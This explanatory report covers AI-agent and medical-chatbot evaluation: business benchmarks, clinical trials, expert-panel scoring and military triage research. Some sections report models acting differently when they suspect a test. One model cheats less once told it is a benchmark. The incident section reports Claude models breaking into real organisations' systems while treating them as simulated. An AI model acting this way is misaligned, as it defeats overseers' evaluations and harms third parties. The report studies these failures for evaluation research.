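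Tests with real customers provide a rough check on simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start real businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, and all 15 lost money. Astra did best, losing $89 on average and making no sales. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the result doesn't contradict the healthy balances in Vending-Bench 2. It does show that a large part of the job is finding willing buyers, which Vending-Bench 2 largely does for the agent.

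### Models that recognise a test

A model may also notice that its world is a simulation. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled the paper about it, including how the simulator computes demand. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It also placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it finished twelfth. Its suspicion may have lowered its score, but it may also have negotiated poorly for other reasons.

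Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice began the prompt by telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1's cheating rate barely changed with the same addition, falling from 57% to 53%. peralice describes these results, which came from a couple of days' work, as very tentative.

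Anthropic's figures suggest that the problem is common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, for which investigators examined the model's internal activity during safety tests. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether the model would behave better or worse outside the test.

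## Trials with human users and records of AI systems in use

AI models played most of the customers, colleagues and patients in the simulations described so far. Trials with real people cost more, take longer and can give very different results. In a British trial, chatbots that could nearly always name a relevant illness from a written case did not help members of the public who asked them about the same case. In Kenyan clinics, one of the same models helped trained staff make fewer errors, at least according to doctors who read their notes.

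### Chatbots and members of the public

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose the care they needed on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

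Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right kind of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions they thought plausible. An answer counted as correct if it included a condition from any of the four lists.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

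| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right kind of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right kind of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

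The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. Since every chatbot group scored below 34.5%, the control group must have scored below about 48%, so most people without a chatbot failed too. The groups did about equally well at choosing the right kind of care. Overall, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

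The comparison with the control group is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to use a chatbot or not. The gap between the models alone and their users is harder to interpret. An answer earned full marks if it included any correct condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Someone with a real headache can check whether their neck is stiff and has a much better reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened or in too much pain to type.

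### Where the information was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they read the whole scenario and in 69% when they talked to a participant. Fewer than 34.5% of participants then included one in their answer. The conversation therefore accounts for a drop of about 26 percentage points, and the step from conversation to answer accounts for at least another 34. This split is approximate because a participant could name a condition that the model never mentioned.

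Part of the first loss occurred because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

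The models made mistakes too. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Others gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia.

In one example, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, but only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to go to an emergency department, which was the right advice for the scenario, a case of such bleeding. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), though here the difference in wording included a medically important fact. A doctor would have asked the first person how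 the headache started, and GPT-4o could have asked too.

The second loss happened after the model had given the right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, which is little better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

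*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's first complaint and the tidy case a benchmark presents. The term describes the first loss well but doesn't cover the second. Even if a model asked every necessary question, somebody would still have to recognise the right answer among several and act on it.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

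Bean and colleagues also tested whether cheaper methods would have predicted these results. They picked 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the relevant questions with how well its users did. This gave 30 pairs of scores, one for each combination of model and scenario.

The MedQA score was higher than the users' score in all 30 pairs for naming conditions and in 26 for choosing care. In several pairs, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so exam scores were a poor predictor of which illnesses users would handle well.

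Some of the lack of correlation is noise. For example, only six questions concerned tinnitus, so one answer changed that score by 17 percentage points. The comparison also covered only three models, too few to tell whether MedQA ranks chatbots correctly. It provides strong evidence that exam scores mispredict the level of performance and fair evidence that they rank topics badly.

Simulated patients did not predict the human participants' results much better. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, instructed to use everyday language, to act as if it had no medical knowledge and not to invent symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right care 57% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants.

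The simulated patients also varied much less than the human participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose wrongly. The table gives the slope of the line that best predicts human scores from simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, people also scored 10 points higher on average, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship.

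| Model | Slope for choosing care | Slope for naming conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Only GPT-4o's slope for choosing care is clearly above zero. With ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide enough to allow a moderate relationship, but not a close one.

This result should lower confidence in the absolute scores from any test with simulated users, including the split instructions of Laban and colleagues and the simulated customers of τ-bench. It casts less doubt on comparisons between models, which Bean and colleagues had too few models to check. A better simulated patient might also predict people more accurately. This one was given the whole scenario and had to be told not to use its medical knowledge, whereas a real patient may not know which symptoms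 matter.

### Newer models

GPT-4o, the best known of the three models, dates from 2024. No published trial appears to have tested members of the public using a model released in 2026, so it is unknown whether the gap has narrowed. A general practitioner who worked on the British trial writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of patient triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain, but gives no figures.

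Researchers have tested newer models mainly without real users. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) examines whether models give in to a patient's own theory of what is wrong, and includes Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of two popular assistants. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, simulates every patient, which makes the comparison between models fair but can't show how differently people would behave. In the dispute over ChatGPT Health, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models from early 2026, but with messages that no patient had written.

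*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a much larger trial, in which 6,360 participants worked through written cases using either an AI chatbot or an ordinary internet search. The trial ended in July 2025, so it also predates the current models.

A model that asks more questions should recover some of what people leave out, and developers are working on this. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes an assistant designed to seek context from users and refined through three interview studies with 33 Americans who had health questions of their own. Interviews with so few people can show what users like, but not whether they make better decisions. It may be harder to keep users from missing the right answer after the model has given it, since a model that knows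 more medicine will not necessarily be better at getting a worried person to pick out the one important sentence in a long reply.

### An automatic safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes for errors during a visit. It showed a green mark if it found no problem, a yellow mark for a moderate concern and a red alert for a serious problem. The clinician had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

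The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, and independent doctors checked a sample of the records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, which implies that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from roughly 35% to 29%.

Penda had to redesign the tool to achieve this. In the first version, clinicians pressed a button when they wanted advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and ignored a lot of correct advice. The second version ran automatically. The designers first had it check the notes as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward changing it. They settled on checking each section of the notes as soon as the clinician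 moved on to the next.

Timing also influenced the choice of model. Penda preferred GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, and found speed more important than the extra accuracy of models that reason at length. A slower model would have scored higher on an exam without a time limit.

Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. The improvement also might not have benefited patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The measured reduction in treatment errors also depended on who checked the visits, with doctors finding a 13% reduction and GPT-4.1 finding 22%.

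Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the tool more rigorously in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which again used GPT-4o. They followed 9,691 patients for 14 days to see whether treatment failed.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups of clinicians were unevenly spread across the clinics, and adjusting for clinic and clinician gave an estimate of slightly fewer failures with the tool. The adjusted difference lay between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one, which could still be worthwhile at four US cents per patient.

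Most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so treatment failure is hard to reduce. Penda's clinics also had good quality checks already. The records did improve, in that experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts, who judged 92% of the advice to be entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the decision to follow it or not was justified in 28.4% of cases. Like members of the public in Britain, clinicians often received good advice and did not use it.

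### Judging the notes and judging the patient

The Kenyan reviewers saw only what clinicians wrote down. If an AI tool prompts a clinician to write fuller notes, the visit can look better than it was. A study in two outpatient clinics in Nigeria was able to check for this.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. The model was GPT-4, according to the study's data archive (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2026). A doctor at the clinic also examined and treated each patient, then assessed the draft and the revised plan without knowing which one the AI had influenced. Academic doctors elsewhere assessed some of the plans from the notes alone.

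The academic doctors preferred the AI-assisted plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With AI advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative but more tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more of the conditions tested for. They were also poor at telling good advice from bad. Abaluck and colleagues report that the health workers followed recommendations that agreed with the doctor's decisions only slightly more often than those that didn't.

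GPT-4 is an old model and two clinics are a small sample, but the disagreement between the two sets of doctors would matter for any model because it concerns how researchers measure success. A reviewer reading a written case is in much the same position as someone answering an exam question. The notes leave out whatever the health worker failed to notice, so the reviewer can't tell that anything is missing.

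### A diagnostic interview before the doctor's appointment

Google's AMIE is an AI system that interviews patients. In earlier studies with trained actors, it matched primary care doctors at diagnosis and in some respects did better. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Each patient had an online conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and the doctor received the transcript. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half of the patients and on Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest, because the larger Pro model had become too slow.

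Eight weeks later, three doctors reviewed the medical records of the 98 patients who had attended their appointments and decided on each patient's most likely diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities had included that diagnosis in 90% of cases, with it among the first three in 75% and at the top in 56%. Doctors who didn't know whether a plan came from AMIE or the clinic rated the two sets of diagnoses about equally, but they found the clinic's treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective. The studies with actors had therefore predicted AMIE's performance with real patients fairly well.

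The conditions were also unusually favourable. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Patients had to speak English, have a single main complaint and use a computer instead of a phone. A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it but never had to, although one doctor corrected AMIE after it told a patient that a past operation was still to come.

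The comparison favoured the clinic's doctors, who could examine the patient and read AMIE's suggestions first. The accuracy figures, however, may favour AMIE, because no test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. Those diagnoses depended on the judgement of doctors who might have seen AMIE's list, and AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these cases than in those confirmed by a test.

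Two patients who started the study had to leave it because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason for their visit listed in the clinic's records. Even a well-run clinic had not established their problems before the conversation began.

### How the user and the interface changed the result

The British trial and the Kenyan studies both used GPT-4o. The model has one score on any given set of exam questions, but it failed to help users in the British trial and improved users' written decisions in the Kenyan studies. The studies used releases of the model some months apart, but that is unlikely to explain the difference. The studies differed much more in who gathered the facts, who chose among the suggestions and what the researchers counted as success.

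| Study | Who decided what to tell the AI | Who acted on its advice | Main measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bean and colleagues | A member of the public | The same person | Condition named and care chosen |
| Korom and colleagues | A clinical officer, through routine notes | The same clinician, after an automatic alert | Errors found in the notes |
| Agweyu and colleagues | A clinical officer, through routine notes | The same clinician, after an automatic alert | Treatment failure within 14 days |
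| Abaluck and colleagues | A health worker, through a draft plan | The same health worker | Judgements of doctors and laboratory tests |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AMIE, by asking the patient | A doctor with the transcript | Correct diagnosis on AMIE's list |

AMIE's 90% is therefore not comparable with the figure of under 34.5% for chatbot users in Britain. A better comparison is the 69% of conversations in which the British chatbots mentioned a relevant condition, because both figures measure what the AI suggested. AMIE may have done better because it led the interview, tracked what information was still missing and summarized what it had understood to the patient before giving an opinion. It also had different patients and a newer model, and the studies can't show how much each difference contributed. It is unknown what patients would have done with AMIE's list without a doctor.

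The user's training matters too. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students who had access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of their answers, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. In a case of a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model succeeded and none of the others did. The cases were already written up, so the students had little information to gather, and they knew enough medicine to judge the model's replies. But trained users can still reject good advice, as the Kenyan and Nigerian staff often did.

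### Models that were told they were in a simulation

Incident reports start from a failure, whereas a clinical trial also counts the patients for whom nothing went wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which analyses four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four occurred in security exercises that the company runs before releasing a model, and the models lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them.

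The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which reached the real internet early in the exercise and kept describing what it found there as an elaborate simulation. When outside security systems reacted to its actions, it took them for scripted characters. In data-frame theory's terms, it seems to have kept its frame by explaining away the evidence. The frame was reasonable at first because it came from the instructions.

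Anthropic's follow-up resembles a matched static and dynamic test. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question in the other 27%.

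The two figures are not quite equivalent, because the copies had to answer a direct question while the original model would have had to raise the question itself. SafeActBench has the same difference between judging a proposed action and remembering to check one. Even so, 72% is a large share to misread for a model that could usually recognise the evidence when it saw it alone, and so would have scored well on a static test of that ability.

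But fixation on a wrong belief can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added clearer signs that the system was real. The model then acknowledged that the system might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message said outright that the system was live on the public internet. Anthropic therefore attributes the model's behavior to recklessness as well as biased reasoning.

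The model's recent actions also seem to have made it more likely to continue. A reminder to leave outside systems alone stopped the model in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's replays, so its stopping may have been luck.

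Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, gave a milder account of the first three cases. The company then considered them closer to operational failures because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. It now says that it relied too heavily on those statements. The interviews with fire commanders raised a similar problem, since people's explanations of a decision may not describe how they made it. With a model, researchers can at least return to the same moment, change one fact and see what happens.

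### Counting incidents

These cases show that the failure can happen outside a simulated world, but not how often. Anthropic had missed it in testing because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and also mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

The useful rate would be the share of runs with accidental internet access in which the model went on to attack a real system, but it can't be calculated from the company's totals. The company's first search covered about 141,000 records of model activity and found three incidents involving six runs, or one in 23,500. A later search of 481 million records confirmed four incidents involving seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The second figure is smaller mainly because that search included a huge number of records in which nothing similar could have occurred.

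Anthropic tried to estimate something similar by recreating the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Those models acted only after writing that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these figures to real systems.

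The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly people search and what they publish. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which came to light in August while staff were gathering records for METR, which is conducting an independent investigation. A company that searches thoroughly and reports what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither. Outside organizations also disclose some incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with Mythos 5 from its own testing, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. But outsiders learn about most of what happens inside an AI company only if the company decides to release it.

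## Criteria for evaluating AI agents that make decisions in changing situations

An AI agent can make good decisions without deciding the way a fire commander does. Commanders consider one option at a time partly because people can keep little in mind and may have only seconds to choose. A computer might compare fifty plans in that time, but it lacks a firefighter's physical experience, such as feeling a spongy roof underfoot, and it loses any information its harness doesn't store. A test that gave marks for recognising a typical situation and acting on the first workable idea would penalise an agent that reached the same good decision by calculation. There is also little evidence that imitating experts helps models. Kopka and Feufel's expert-style prompts produced only a small gain, and almost none for the newest model.

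It makes more sense to derive the criteria from what a situation demands of any decision-maker, human or program. A fire, for example, keeps growing while either one deliberates. Developers can then choose how their agent meets those demands, but the people who work alongside it have to follow what it is doing and take over when it fails. An agent whose decisions are good but baffling may therefore make the team worse. Testing the agent with real teammates would reveal this problem without prescribing how it makes decisions.

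### Eight criteria and a final check

1. The agent has to find the problem and the relevant facts. Agents in SafeActBench often failed at this step. In a 2026 test by the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, models up to GPT-5 and Grok 4 did well on final diagnoses but poorly at the open-ended start of a case. Testers can make the decisive facts available only through questions or inspections, and count how many the agent has found before its first irreversible action. This is laborious, because designers have to write answers to useless questions as well as useful ones.

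2. The situation changes on its own clock, including while the model generates text. The measure is the time between a fact becoming available and the agent acting on it. Scores then depend partly on the speed of the server, so testers have to report the hardware or charge a fixed amount of simulated time for each word.

3. Actions have lasting effects. A crew sent to one door can't be at another, and nobody can unsend an email. Testers can record irreversible losses and which good options remain open at set times. The simulator has to work out the consequences of moves its designers never expected, which takes far more work than an answer key.

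4. At least one early cue misleads, and testers score how long the agent takes to revise its explanation. Otherwise a lucky first guess looks the same as careful checking. Other versions of the scenario need a truthful first report, or an agent could score well by distrusting everything. The extra versions add to the cost, and experts have to agree in advance on when the first explanation becomes untenable.

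5. Acting, waiting and asking for help can each be right. If action is always right, haste wins, and if caution is always right, an agent that does nothing wins. Testers should report premature actions, harmful delays and needless calls for help separately. Combining them into one score means deciding how many false alarms are worth one missed emergency, which is a value judgement.

6. The path counts as well as the outcome. An agent can break a rule and get away with it, or decide well and be unlucky. Testers can check the log for forbidden actions, missed checks and unnecessary risks. Reading logs is slow, and graders may penalise any route that an expert wouldn't have taken, so they should mark only steps that matter in themselves.

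7. Testers repeat the runs. They should report how many scenarios the agent passes every time (pass^*k*) and what happens in its worst runs. If an agent succeeds in 80% of 20 runs, the margin of error is about 18 points either way, and with 100 runs it is still about 8. Even 300 runs without a serious failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

8. Real users or teammates take part if the system will have them in use. Simulated patients predicted real people's results poorly in the British chatbot trial. The measure is how well people do with the agent, compared with similar people without it. Such trials are slow enough that a newer model may replace the tested one before the results appear.

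As a final check, the system's owner compares its results in real use with what the tests predicted. The comparison should cover both the level of performance and the ranking of systems or versions. Weak systems are rarely deployed, so restriction of range is a problem here too. One remedy is to have several systems make recommendations on live cases while people continue to make the decisions. This can show how well each system assesses a situation, but not how it handles the consequences of its own actions.

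### Stopping a simulation to ask what the agent knows

A log records what an agent did but not whether it understood the situation. Endsley's method tests understanding by stopping a simulation without warning, blanking the screens, and asking the participant what is there, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record.

Stopping frequently to ask questions could disturb a person's work. With an AI agent, testers can save its state, question a copy and then discard the copy, while the original run continues unaffected. They must also decide whether the copy may use its tools. If it can't, it can answer only from what its harness has kept in its context. If it can, the test also measures whether it can find the answer.

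The wording of a question can reveal the problem to the AI. Claude Mythos 5, for example, usually recognised that a system was real when asked directly but seldom raised the question unprompted. Testers can reduce this effect by asking the same neutral questions at every stop, including in versions where nothing is wrong.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee a sensible action. Mythos 5 often went ahead even after acknowledging that its target might be real. Testers should therefore compare each answer with the agent's next action. This helps them distinguish an agent that doesn't know where a fire is, and needs better information or inference, from one that knows but still sends its crew to the wrong place.

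### Expert panels instead of an answer key

Endsley's method needs a known answer. A simulator can record where a fire is, but in medicine there may be no agreed answer to how much a new finding should change a doctor's mind. Medical educators measure this kind of judgement with the script concordance test. In an example from *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018), a 63-year-old woman has weakness on her left side. The examinee is considering a stroke, learns that she uses an oestrogen cream every day, and rates the effect of this on the diagnosis from −2 (ruled out or nearly so) to +2 (certain or nearly so), with 0 for no effect.

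A panel of experienced doctors first takes the test independently. An answer's score is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. In an example from the guide *Script Concordance Tests*, 15 members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. Those answers get 1, 0.13 and 0.07 points, and the two answers nobody chose get none.

Language models have done worse on these tests than on ordinary medical exams. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reports results for four 2024 models on 750 questions. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but fell short of senior trainees and fully qualified specialists. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, McCoy and colleagues published a later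 version with ten models, in which o3 scored highest at 67.8%. The models gave too many extreme answers and often failed to recognise when new information should change nothing.

The scoring method may exaggerate this weakness. *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, 2013) showed that extreme answers earn less credit on average. It reanalysed an earlier test and found that a candidate who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the real candidates. That test had a panel of only eight, so Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the analysis on three tests with at least 15 panel members each. Answering 0 throughout would have earned about 52% on each, while real candidates averaged 59% to 68%. On one test, 52% matched the medical students' average.

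Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview also scored 52% in McCoy's study. The questions were different, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the match is a reason not to treat such scores as simple measures of reasoning. Lubarsky and colleagues found that answering 0 to every question stopped giving an advantage on one test once they had removed enough questions that 0 was the panel's most common answer on fewer than 7% of those left. But the removed questions are the ones that test whether someone can ignore an irrelevant fact, which was hard for the models.

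*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adapted the format to cases that unfold over time, using 194 cases based on real emergency patients. At each step, a model received a new finding, rated its effect on a possible diagnosis and ranked all the candidate diagnoses. Two emergency doctors rated the same steps, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so exact agreement with an expert would be an unreasonable standard for a model.

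In *ER-Reason*, the correlation between the two doctors' final rankings was 0.77. The best of the eight models, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.63 with the agreed ranking. Seven of the eight named the right diagnosis more often when they received the evidence in steps than when they received it all at once, with GPT-5.2 Thinking rising from 62% to 70%. Rating each finding may have helped them, since the all-at-once version asked only for the diagnosis. Each new finding arrived regardless of the model's answer, so *ER-Reason* tests how a model revises a diagnosis but not how it chooses tests or handles the consequences of its own mistakes.

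Scoring against an expert panel also has limits. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, notes that its scores measure agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an outside standard. That opinion deserves most trust where Kahneman and Klein's two conditions hold: the situation offers reliable cues, and the experts have had adequate opportunity to learn them. Panel-based scores may also reveal only large differences in skill. In *Assessment of Emergency Medicine Residents’ Clinical Reasoning*, senior doctors outscored trainees who were in their first three years, but the trainees' scores didn't differ significantly by year of training.

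Experts are also expensive. Lubarsky and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends at least 15 panel members when much depends on the result. AI graders may reduce the cost. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models agreed with an expert panel more closely than a second human panel did. But the second panel scored only 30 cases, and its correlations with the first ranged from 0.11 to 0.40, so the jury's closer agreement is weak evidence that it can replace experts. A jury of models may also share the blind spots of the models it grades.

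### Battlefield triage and the In the Moment programme

Experts can also disagree because they have different priorities. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced In the Moment, a US military research programme on decisions that have no agreed right answer. The programme began with battlefield triage, in which a medic decides whom to treat first.

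DARPA planned to compare an algorithm's triage decisions with the spread of trusted medics' decisions, an idea that came from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places. Researchers can compare an algorithm's line with the spread of the radiologists' lines, and if it falls inside that spread over many trials, they count the algorithm as comparable to the experts.

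Checking whether an agent's choices fall within the range of experts' choices works less well for a series of decisions than for a single one. One medic might move every casualty to safety before treating anyone, while another might treat them where they lie. If an agent moves half of the casualties and then starts treating, each step might fall within the experts' range even though neither medic would accept the whole plan. Testers would have to compare whole sequences of decisions.

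The programme describes medics by attributes such as how much they favour their own unit or how much weight they give to whether a patient caused the incident. *ALIGN* (2025) illustrates the second attribute with two injured people, a thief and someone who had tried to stop the theft. A model instructed to give moral merit heavy weight treated the other person before the thief. In one contractor's system, described in Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a simple formula picks the option closest to a particular medic's profile.

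McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested such systems with 64 military medical staff. Each person saw decisions by an AI matched to their priorities and by an unmatched one. They preferred to delegate to the matched AI in 85% of forced choices, which equals the programme's second-phase target. The correlation between similarity and trust ratings was about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. The two results are compatible because a small but consistent advantage can decide most two-way choices.

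Neither figure measures whether patients would do better. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as willingness to delegate, and a medic who unfairly favours his own unit may be willing to delegate to an AI with the same bias. The result also gives little evidence of how people respond when they know they are judging an AI. In the British trials described in Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the medics learned only after the exercise that they had been judging one.

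One finding supports the use of static questions. McVay and colleagues report that people's answers to written scenarios predicted their behaviour in a freer virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated casualties. They don't say how strong the relationship was. But a questionnaire may well be better at predicting what people care about than whether they will notice a hidden injury.

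### A worked example: the warehouse fire

This scenario is invented, and fire officers would need to check its details before anyone used it. An AI agent directs simulated crews by radio at a warehouse fire. It can ask questions, send people to look, order more crews, wait, or hand over command to a human chief. Time continues to pass in the scenario while the agent generates text.

| Minute | What happens | How the agent can find out |
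| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A worker reports smoke around pallets at the front loading dock and says that all the staff are out | First message |
| 2 | The first crew arrives and sees dark smoke at the dock | Crew's report |
| 4 | The smoke stays dark, although water has been on the pallets for a minute | By asking the crew |
| 6 | The back wall is hot | By sending someone to check |
| 8 | Smoke comes through the roof at the back | Crew's report |
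| 14 | The roof over the storage racks becomes unsafe | By sending someone to check |

The fire is in the storage racks at the back, but smoke has drifted under the roof to the dock. An electrician is working in a back room. The worker's statement about the staff is true, but contractors sign a separate visitors' book. A second crew normally arrives six minutes after the agent requests it.

The smoke is the misleading cue, but its color also provides the evidence needed to correct the mistake. If the water were reaching the fire, the smoke should have begun to turn white, as the commander at the plastics factory knew. The designers decide in advance that a fire at the dock is a reasonable explanation until minute 4, doubtful from minute 4 to minute 8, and untenable after that.

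In the first run, the agent sends the crew into the dock. At minute 5, it requests an update on the smoke, is told it is still dark and attributes this to plastic packaging. At minute 8, it is told about the smoke at the back and requests a second crew, but leaves the first in place. It orders everyone out at minute 12. By then, the electrician has smelled smoke and left on his own. Nobody is hurt, and half the stock survives.

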